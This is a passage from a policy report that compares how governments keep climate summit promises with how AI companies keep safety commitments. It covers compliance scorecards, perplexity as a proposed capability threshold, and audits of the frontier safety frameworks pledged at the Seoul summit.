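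The milestone was flawed, however, because governments never agreed what counted as climate finance. Most of the money came as loans, which recipients have to repay, and donors chose which projects to count. The charity Oxfam put the true value of the $116 billion at no more than $35 billion. In 2024, at a conference in Baku, rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, again from a wide variety of sources. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, still listed climate finance among the main rifts at Antalya.

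### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who want summits to set goals for AI often cite climate as a model. AI lacks some of the conditions that made climate targets possible and some of those that made them hard.

Climate negotiators have an agreed way to convert methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide and add everything up. AI has no comparable unit for danger. A model can be expert at finding security flaws and poor at planning experiments, and no accepted formula combines these abilities into one score.

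Climate scientists also know roughly how emissions relate to harm. According to UNEP, five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. Nobody can say how much an extra point on an AI test adds to the chance of a disaster. The harm may depend less on the model's score than on who uses the model, what it can connect to and how well its developer guards it.

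Limits on AI should be easier to negotiate than climate targets because fewer parties are involved. Climate targets involve nearly 200 governments and depend on billions of people who drive, heat their homes and eat beef, while a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable AI models. But a single defector can do more damage in AI. The United States' departure from the Paris Agreement adds less than a tenth of a degree to projected warming. If one leading AI company ignored a limit on capabilities, its rivals might drop the limit within months.

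AI also develops much faster. If a five-year stocktake cycle had begun when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, the first stocktake would not yet have taken place, but AI agents have already broken into a government database. Climate negotiators have had time to miss a target, plan a new path and try again. An overshoot of 1.5 °C might be partly reversible at great expense, but a company cannot take back a dangerous model once it has released it for anyone to download.

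Verification differs less between climate and AI than it seems, because outsiders can check only part of each. They can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from its fuel use, because burning millions of tonnes of coal is hard to hide. Emissions from forests and farmland are much less certain. In AI, outsiders can see large data centres and count the chips that companies buy, but they can't see what a company is training or how capable the result is unless the company gives them access.

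### AI's search for a number

The Seoul ministers' plan to define severe risk was the closest an AI summit has come to seeking a threshold like the 2 °C climate target. The statement governments signed in Paris nine months later included no such threshold.

Compromise could have produced a number, as it did when governments set climate targets. But the climate record since Copenhagen looks much like Barrett and Dannenberg's games with an unknown threshold, in which agreeing on a target did little to change behaviour.

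Lawmakers have tried counting computation instead. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law of 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶. Computation is easy to define and fairly easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some of the most capable models.

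OpenAI has proposed measuring capability more directly. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

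A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. If it improves to one fifth, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit on perplexity would therefore be a floor, and a company would need to prove its safeguards before going below it.

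The idea is attractive because perplexity is a single number, takes little effort to calculate, and has generally fallen as models have become more capable. In those respects, perplexity is closer to a tonne of carbon dioxide than most AI tests are.

In a reply published four days later, Kaplan said that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could stop just above the floor and continue with reinforcement learning, which would make the model more dangerous without changing its score. It could also make the model worse at predicting the test text while leaving its other abilities intact.

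The Kyoto Protocol counted emissions inside each country's borders, and if Aichele and Felbermayr are right, some of the pollution moved to where the treaty did not count it. Researchers could detect the shift because they had a better measure, the carbon footprint. AI companies have no equivalent yet, so a limit on perplexity could appear to work while capabilities kept rising.

Kaplan is an executive at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and a company that might reach the floor soon has reasons to oppose it. But the objections don't depend on who makes them, and Kaplan also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. Companies could regularly report such figures, measured on text they had not seen, to an outside body long before they agreed on any limit. Climate negotiators followed the same order, with industrialised countries reporting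 their emissions under the Rio treaty from the 1990s, years before the Kyoto caps applied to them.

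## Scorecards of G7, G20 and climate-initiative promises

Few summit promises can be measured as clearly as tonnes of carbon dioxide. Leaders more often promise to "support" or "promote" something, so somebody has to judge whether they did. Researchers and volunteers coordinated from the University of Toronto have judged this every year since 1996 for the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies plus the European Union. They later began scoring the G20, which adds emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil.

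### How the Toronto method works

Scorers first split a summit's final text into separate promises. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a promise must concern future action, commit the leaders politically and be specific enough to measure. "We pledge" normally counts, but "we welcome" does not. A pledge to import less energy by conserving it and by developing new sources counts as two promises because it names two methods.

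A summit can produce hundreds of promises, so the researchers choose a sample. They look mainly for important promises that cover the summit's range of subjects. They can also favour promises that governments could at least partly keep within a year, and ones on which reliable information exists.

Each member then receives a score for each promise:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
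- −1 for failing to act, or for doing the opposite

The researchers average these scores and usually publish the result as a percentage. If *S* is the average, the percentage is

*P* = 50 × (*S* + 1)

Suppose that 20 members make a promise, and 11 comply fully, 6 partly and 3 not at all. The average is (11 − 3)/20, or 0.40, which the formula turns into 70 percent. Yet only 55 percent of the members fully kept the promise. Quite different results can produce the same figure:

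| Complied fully | Complied partly | Did not comply | Average | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 14 | 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 70% |

If all 20 members started work and none finished, the group would score 50 percent.

Readers often mistake the percentage for the share of promises kept. Clean50's *Climate Diplomacy in an Age of Crisis* said that G7 leaders had followed through on 92 percent of their priority promises from the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy. The 92 percent was converted from an average score of +0.83, which could result from only 83 percent of the individual scores being +1.

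### What counts as keeping a promise

Scorers search public documents and news reports for anything a government did to carry out the promise. The weakest evidence is an official repeating the promise in a speech. Stronger evidence includes a task force, a budget or a new law. The scorers do not have to show that the summit caused any of it. Under the manual, they look for "new or altered effort", but they may also credit a government that fulfils a promise by chance. The scores therefore measure follow-through and cannot show what would have happened without the summit.

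Scorers record −1 if they find no evidence either way, which may penalize governments that publish little. The rules are more generous to active governments, because a scorer who has found enough supportive actions for full marks, at least eight or so, can stop looking and note that there are more. A large government does so much in a year that eight actions supporting a vague promise should be easy to find.

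Scorers also have a lot of discretion. An analyst writes guidelines for each promise that set out how much action earns each score, and two careful analysts could easily set different thresholds. The researchers invite corrections and will change a score if new evidence appears.

### The latest scores

The most recent full reports are *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) and *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). The last column of this table is a count of the individual scores they list.

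| Summit | Promises scored | Reported average | Individual scores of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, Rio de Janeiro | 13 of 174 | 70% | 50% |
| G7, Kananaskis | 20 of 148 | 80% | 66% |

Outright failure was rare, accounting for 9 percent of G20 scores and 6 percent of G7 scores. Much of the difference between the reported average and full compliance comes from work governments had started but not finished.

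The G20 result is close to that group's long-run average of 71 percent. The G7 result is slightly above its long-run average of 78 percent but well below the scores of its four previous summits, which ranged from 90 to 96 percent. These averages are based on small samples. Saudi Gazette's *G20 members achieve 79% compliance with 2022 Bali commitments* (2023) called the Bali summit's score "impressive", but the score covered 15 of 223 promises.

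The United States came last on the Rio promises, with 27 percent, but scored 73 percent on the Kananaskis ones. President Biden agreed to the Rio text two months before leaving office, and President Trump agreed to the Kananaskis texts. The two sets of promises differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the American government seems to have mostly kept promises that suited the president in office and to have been little constrained by what his predecessor had agreed to.

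The wording of a promise can greatly affect a country's score, as two biodiversity commitments show. At Rio, the G20 reaffirmed its commitment to the "swift, full, and effective implementation" of a global agreement on nature, and the United States scored −1. At Kananaskis, the G7 promised "actions that support biological diversity", and every member, including the United States, scored +1. The two scoring periods overlapped by about five months. A government can meet the G7 promise with almost any conservation project, even if its other policies harm nature.

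The other three Kananaskis promises with perfect scores were to promote investment in quantum technology, enhance border management, and continue working with poorer countries on infrastructure. Governments were already doing all three. The promise with the lowest score, 31 percent, required a new document that anyone could look for, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals that included minimum standards the market would have to meet.

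### Digital and AI promises

Promises about digital technology score about as well on compliance as other promises. *G7 France* (Scott) reports that G7 members averaged 74 percent on the 22 digital promises assessed. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) reports a G20 average of 75 percent from 19 assessments.

The figure for AI alone is much higher. John Kirton, who directs the Toronto research, reported an average score of 92 percent for the G7's AI promises and concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). He wrote the paper for a round table that Amazon Web Services helped to organise. G7 leaders made 57 AI promises from 2018 to 2024, but the researchers had scored only four of them. Among those four, a promise to promote retraining for workers scored 75 percent, one to "continue to explore ways"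 to share research on AI scored 100 percent, and one to "aim to rally all partners" around a common approach scored 94 percent.

None of those three requires a government to restrict anything. The two AI promises scored after Kananaskis, on helping small firms adopt AI and using it in energy systems, are also about spreading the technology. Both scored 88 percent. We can infer little from high scores on such promises about whether governments would delay a profitable model for safety tests.

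### What goes with higher scores

The Toronto researchers have looked for features of promises that are associated with better compliance. They record whether each promise has these "catalysts", such as a numerical target, a deadline of a year or less, or a named organisation to carry out the work. In Kirton's 2026 review of the results by subject, strongly worded commitments scored higher on energy and the economy, those with short deadlines on climate, and those with follow-up meetings of ministers on climate, employment and the environment.

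These findings are plausible and fit the idea that deadlines force officials to act, but they are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Leaders may be most willing to set deadlines for work they know will be finished, and ministers may meet most often on subjects their governments already care about. The size of the effect is also unclear. In *G7 France*, the 2026 collection that also includes Scott's paper, Pirzada reports 76 percent compliance for G7 climate promises with deadlines, slightly below the G7's average for all subjects.

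Kirton also argues that compliance is higher on subjects with more promises. The economy fits this pattern, with the most G20 promises and the highest score. But development has the second-largest number of promises and scores only 68 percent, while terrorism has few and scores 77 percent. If the number of promises matters at all, it probably matters less than the subject.

Governments have been slow to adopt the catalysts. The G20 Research Group found that very few of the promises made at the 2025 Johannesburg summit require anyone to monitor or report on progress.

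### The promise to end fossil-fuel subsidies

A promise that is hard to keep is a better test than an easy one. At their 2009 summit in Pittsburgh, G20 leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term". Such subsidies make petrol, gas or electricity cheaper, so removing them can anger drivers and sometimes cause riots.

The leaders did not define "inefficient", so each country could decide which of its subsidies the promise covered. They also set no year for meeting it. The Toronto scorers take the medium term to have meant five or six years, while Press Portal's *South Africas G20 Presidency Marks Key Progress On Climate Cooperation* (2025) gives the deadline as 2020. Leaders are unlikely to be embarrassed for missing a deadline that observers can't agree on.

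Scoring such a promise year by year is awkward. Under the Toronto manual, a country can comply in the first years while cutting less than a sixth of its subsidies annually. After 2014, it gets +1 only if it has finished or is about to, 0 if it is close and taking substantial measures, and −1 otherwise. A government that trimmed its subsidies slightly every year could therefore go from +1 to −1 without changing its policy.

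Some countries did act. India stopped controlling diesel prices in October 2014, and Indonesia ended most petrol subsidies a few months later. But oil prices were falling sharply at the time, so the reforms cost drivers little, and both governments had long wanted to save the money. China and the United States reviewed each other's subsidies in 2016, and other pairs of countries followed. Most summit promises receive less scrutiny than this.

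Overall, progress on phasing out fossil-fuel subsidies has been poor. The International Energy Agency estimated global subsidies for using fossil fuels at roughly $300 billion in 2009 and more than $1 trillion in 2022. The agency counts the gap between the world price and what consumers pay, so much of the rise came from the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The total also includes countries outside the G20. Even so, the figures do not show a phase-out.

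According to Press Portal, the G20 did not mention the phase-out in 2025. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen likewise note that the G7 left clean energy commitments out of its 2025 documents. These omissions expose a weakness in annual scorecards. The researchers score what leaders promised at the latest summit, so a group of governments could raise its average score by not repeating promises it was failing to keep.

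Together with the American scores, the subsidy case suggests that high averages come largely from promises that require little of governments, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. A fairer test would apply the same scoring to the year before each summit. If governments already scored 75 percent before making the promises, a score of 80 percent afterwards would look much less impressive.

The scores also don't measure results. Larionova (2012), in *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation*, used the same three-point scale for seven subjects, including fossil-fuel subsidies, and stated that the exercise did not estimate the impact of G20 actions. The Toronto manual proposes gauging a summit's potential impact by multiplying each member's score by the size of its economy. In its example from 2020, the United States, with a score of 59 percent, has about ten times the potential impact of Australia,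 with 91 percent, because the American economy is so much larger. The calculation doesn't account for whether any of the policies worked.

### Initiatives launched at climate summits

Governments, cities, companies and charities also use climate summits to launch voluntary partnerships, such as ones to spread solar power or clean up heavy industry. These partnerships resemble the side agreements that accompany AI summits, and researchers have tracked the climate partnerships long enough to see their outcomes.

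*Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits* (Chan, Hale and colleagues, 2022) compared what 276 of these initiatives were set up to do with what they produced. For instance, an initiative meant to train officials should hold courses, and one meant to spread knowledge should produce publications. By this standard, performance varied widely. Initiatives from later summits did no better than those from earlier ones, so the output gave no evidence that organisers were learning from experience.

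Initiatives with stronger organisation, including a secretariat and monitoring, tended to produce more. Summit hosts could require both before featuring an initiative. That might help, but committed sponsors are also more likely to pay for a secretariat, so requiring one for a half-hearted project might achieve much less than this pattern suggests.

The NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2022 after reviewing 601 initiatives launched since 2013. About 85 percent were still active, but since 2019 a growing share had produced little or nothing relevant to their goals. The institute suggests that this was because initiatives did the easiest tasks first and COVID-19 disrupted their work. It had also more than doubled the number of initiatives it covered, so comparisons with its earlier reports are less certain.

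NewClimate also estimated how much 12 initiatives from around the 2021 Glasgow summit could add to existing national pledges. Cuts in the sectors they covered could close about three-quarters of the 14-billion-tonne gap between the pledges for 2030 and a path to 1.5 °C. But if the governments that had signed up kept all their promises, emissions would fall by only about 4 billion tonnes more than under their national pledges, partly because many had already included the same action in those pledges. Researchers have rarely subtracted what governments had already promised elsewhere.

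Another 7 billion tonnes depended on more governments joining. The initiatives were supposed to pressure those governments to join, but membership had barely changed since Glasgow. This matches the survey finding that shaming does little to persuade outsiders to join an agreement.

In *Ten Years of Paris Agreement*, Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma (2025) of CEEW, a research institute in New Delhi, checked how many climate initiatives had met their goals. They studied 203 initiatives launched between 2015 and 2024 in which national governments played a major part.

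| Status | Share of initiatives |
|---|---|
| Achieved the stated goals | About 5% |
| Regular updates, goals not yet met | 39% |
| Occasional updates, little evidence of delivery | 32% |
| Stalled, inactive or silent since the launch | Over 20% |

The 5 percent figure is less bad than it sounds, because many initiatives have had little time to finish. Launches rose sharply after 2019 and peaked at 46 in Dubai in 2023. However, regular updates are a weak sign of success, since an organisation can report on its own activities for years without cutting emissions.

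All the initiatives had a stated goal, but 53 percent had no clearly defined target and only 28 percent had a budget. Most of those that succeeded had begun with clear targets. Without a clear target, it is almost impossible to show that an initiative has failed, which may be part of the attraction for the governments that launch it. Host countries have a particular incentive to launch initiatives, because a long list of announcements makes their summit look productive. The United Kingdom, which hosted the Glasgow summit, led 33 of the 203 initiatives, more than any other country.

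### When companies miss their targets

Companies' own climate targets are usually easier to check, because they tend to name a percentage and a year. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes*, tracked 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020. They found that 88 companies (8 percent) missed their targets and 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on theirs without disclosing a result. The remaining 633 (61 percent) met theirs.

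The companies' success rate is 88 percent if researchers exclude targets with no reported outcome, and 61 percent if they count non-reporting as failure, as the Toronto scorers do. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since companies that meet their targets have good reason to publish the result. Some of the successes may also owe more to easy targets or to the pandemic, which cut travel and production in 2020, than to the companies' efforts.

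Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures. Share prices did not react noticeably, environmental ratings did not fall, and shareholders did not file more climate proposals. When the companies first announced their targets, however, their press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings improved.

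## Audits of promises made by AI companies

Researchers have checked AI companies' public promises more thoroughly than reporters checked the corporate climate targets. The most important set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK Government added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, and the page now lists twenty companies.

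### What the companies promised at Seoul

The text contains eight commitments, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote the central ones. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it
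- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

Publishing a document costs a company little, while stopping work on a model could cost it months of sales as its competitors carry on. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can promise to stop with little financial risk if it chooses a threshold its models are unlikely to reach.

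### Who published a framework

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the companies' frameworks. The table lists Zhu's dates for the first versions and the signatories that have not published a framework.

| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Naver (June), Magic (July) |
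| In the week before the Paris summit | Meta (3 February), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February) |
| During the Paris summit | xAI, as a draft (10 February), Cohere (11 February) |
| After the Paris summit | NVIDIA (17 February) |
| Not by September 2026 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

Nine of the twenty signatories therefore published on time, and three more were at most a week late. Zhang and colleagues counted eight without a framework, and none of those eight had published one by September 2026.

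Some researchers count six missing frameworks instead of eight. The difference is due to IBM and Samsung, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models. IBM summarised the governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Neither document is a full plan for handling severe risks, so eight seems the fairer count.

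Some of the missing companies are prominent. Mistral is the leading AI developer in Europe, and Z.ai is one of the best-known in China. Z.ai's chief executive has signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, but the company still has not published a safety plan, which is a far less drastic step.

### What the frameworks contain

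A company can publish a framework that leaves out what it promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had published a plan that included the core of the Seoul text.

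METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, which is a more useful comparison because it reflects what companies have already shown to be possible.

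The weakest parts are the ones an outsider would need to catch a broken promise. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the whole decision to xAI. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether a model can go ahead, with ten scoring at least 50 percent.

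Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's third-place ranking with caution.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework but received D−, only one step below xAI, partly because they have safety teams. The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and it gives companies credit for answering its survey. Still, its panel and Stelling's team both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and criticize vague thresholds.

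### Whether companies follow them

There is very little public evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of theirs, though for Anthropic this is based on the company's own account. It describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs two years after the Seoul summit.

In one case, a framework does seem to have changed a company's behaviour. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the thresholds in its framework. It therefore tightened its protections against theft and misuse, as the framework required. In the terms used at the start, this is an outcome, not just an output. But Anthropic had adopted its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the change can't be attributed to the summit.

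The clearest apparent breach involves xAI. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month later, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had missed the Seoul deadline for a finished framework five months before the release, which weakens any defence that the draft was not binding.

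Google's case is less clear. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published the safety documentation some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling this a breach of the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The two sides disagree partly about whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

The same problem arises with models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had used one of its models widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. An agent that can act on a company's own systems could do damage well before any customer gets it. The Seoul promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle" should cover that period. Companies must also assess a model before "deploying" it, but it is unclear whether giving it to staff counts.

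Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How the frameworks changed

Companies can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Zhu tracked each commitment across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 substantive changes, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

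Some of these changes are small. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Others concern the central question of when to stop. OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing a model rated "high" risk, but its second allows release with safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubled the recent pace of AI research. The company removed the number in 2025, in an update that it said had "sharpened" its thresholds.

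The 75 percent figure makes the trend look worse than it is because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Zhu also counted changes that made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another as weakenings, but excluding them lowers the share only to 70 percent. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the coding, although Anthropic's own frameworks are part of the sample, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions.

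When companies published an account of a revision, 64 percent of the important changes were not clearly identifiable from it. The figure falls to 30 percent if naming the general area of a change counts as identifying it. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

The most important retreat has been from promises to pause development if safety measures are inadequate. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem by stopping alone. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. These four are among the six companies whose frameworks had all three core elements in METR's comparison. The institute's index did not cover the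 other two, G42 and Microsoft.

This is close to what the shallow-promise objection predicts. Most signatories kept the easy promise to publish, but the leading companies loosened the more demanding one as their models approached the point where it might apply. Anthropic's argument describes the prisoner's dilemma accurately, but the companies knew about their competitors when they signed at Seoul, and the Seoul wording quoted above has no exception for competition.

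### The White House commitments

The fullest audit of company promises examines eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies agreed to them in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For example, the commitment on protecting unreleased models became three questions, about cybersecurity, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access.

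A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the action described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, had the six highest scores.

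The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has in effect stolen the model. The average score on this measure was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The companies promised to publish what they were doing only in the commitment on public reporting. The audit is therefore a better measure of openness than of compliance. High scores can overstate compliance, because a company could earn points for something as easy as supporting AI education.

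Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, saying what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies might give self-serving answers, but a summit host could request the reports at no cost, and they would give researchers evidence on a question they otherwise have to guess at.

### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 also has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which came out of its Hiroshima process in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they apply it by filling in a standard questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Because the companies all answer the same questions, their reports are easier to compare than safety frameworks.

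However, only some companies have taken part. Of the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have submitted reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The other three companies are Chinese. The reports are also self-descriptions, so they have the same weakness as the progress reports that participants gave at Seoul.

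### From promise to law

Legislators had already turned some of the Seoul promises into legal duties, so Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was only partly right to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

| Rule | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for developers from August 2025 | The act obliges developers to manage severe risks. Those that follow the code keep a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office |
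| California's Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nearly the same as California, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Under the code, companies send their frameworks to a regulator, so Mistral could satisfy European officials without keeping its Seoul promise to publish its framework.

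California's law requires each company to follow its own framework, but does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. A company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. The law could encourage vague promises, since companies can be fined for breaking precise ones. In Zhu's figures, 78 percent of changes weakened a commitment in three revisions before the law took effect, compared with 72 percent in five afterwards. These figures show no sign of the problem so far, but eight revisions are too few to settle the matter.

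### Did Seoul produce the frameworks?

The Seoul summit may not deserve the credit for companies' safety frameworks, since three companies already had them. METR had introduced the idea in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one, so frameworks were spreading before any company promised them at a summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) shows that Magic, a small developer that was not an original signatory, published its own in July 2024. European law would also have forced many of the other companies to write something by August 2025. For a company like Microsoft, the summit may have brought the document forward by only six months.

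The publication dates are the best evidence that summits led companies to publish frameworks. Seven companies published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, and no others have done so since. That cluster is hard to explain without the Paris deadline, because California's law did not yet exist and the European duties were still half a year away. Summits may also have influenced the earlier frameworks, since Google DeepMind published its first one four days before the Seoul meeting.

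All twelve companies with frameworks signed the commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published a framework. This is weak evidence that signing led companies to publish frameworks, because companies that were willing to write one were also more willing to sign. Within China, signing seems to have made no difference, because none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework either. Seventeen Chinese companies made similar safety promises in China in December 2024, but a later survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

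The Seoul summit therefore probably caused several companies to publish a framework when they did, and perhaps caused a few to write one at all. In Stelling and colleagues' ratings, the nine companies whose frameworks came after Seoul average 16 percent, compared with 29 percent for the three that already had one. Some of that gap reflects the extra time the early companies have had to revise, and some is what one would expect from companies that wrote a framework mainly to meet a deadline.

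The Seoul summit may have had a larger effect through legislation. Zhang and colleagues report that the voluntary frameworks informed the rules in the European Union, California and New York. Legislators could have copied the three early frameworks even if the summit had not taken place. But by the time California passed its law in September 2025, twelve companies in several countries had published frameworks, which made it much harder for a developer to argue that requiring one was impractical.

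## Histories of meetings on genetic engineering, nuclear material, the internet and military AI

Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies promised at Seoul are less than two years old. Meetings about older technologies took place long enough ago that historians can trace what scientists and governments did afterwards.

A case history can make some explanations much less likely, though it can't show what would have happened without a meeting. Historians usually begin with the order of events, because a conference can't have caused a law that officials had already drafted. They then look for documents in which officials cite the conference or copy its wording. They also ask what other pressures favored the same outcome, as Putnam did for the Bonn summit of 1978.

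A law passed soon after a summit may have other origins. On 3 December 2015, the organisers of a summit in Washington warned against using gene editing to make babies. About two weeks later, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of it. Members of the House of Representatives had already put the ban into a draft spending bill that summer.

### Asilomar

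In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying, say, a gene from a cancer virus. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting had discussed the dangers. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored the request, but historians know of nobody who did.

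The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Around 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* also mentions policymakers and journalists.

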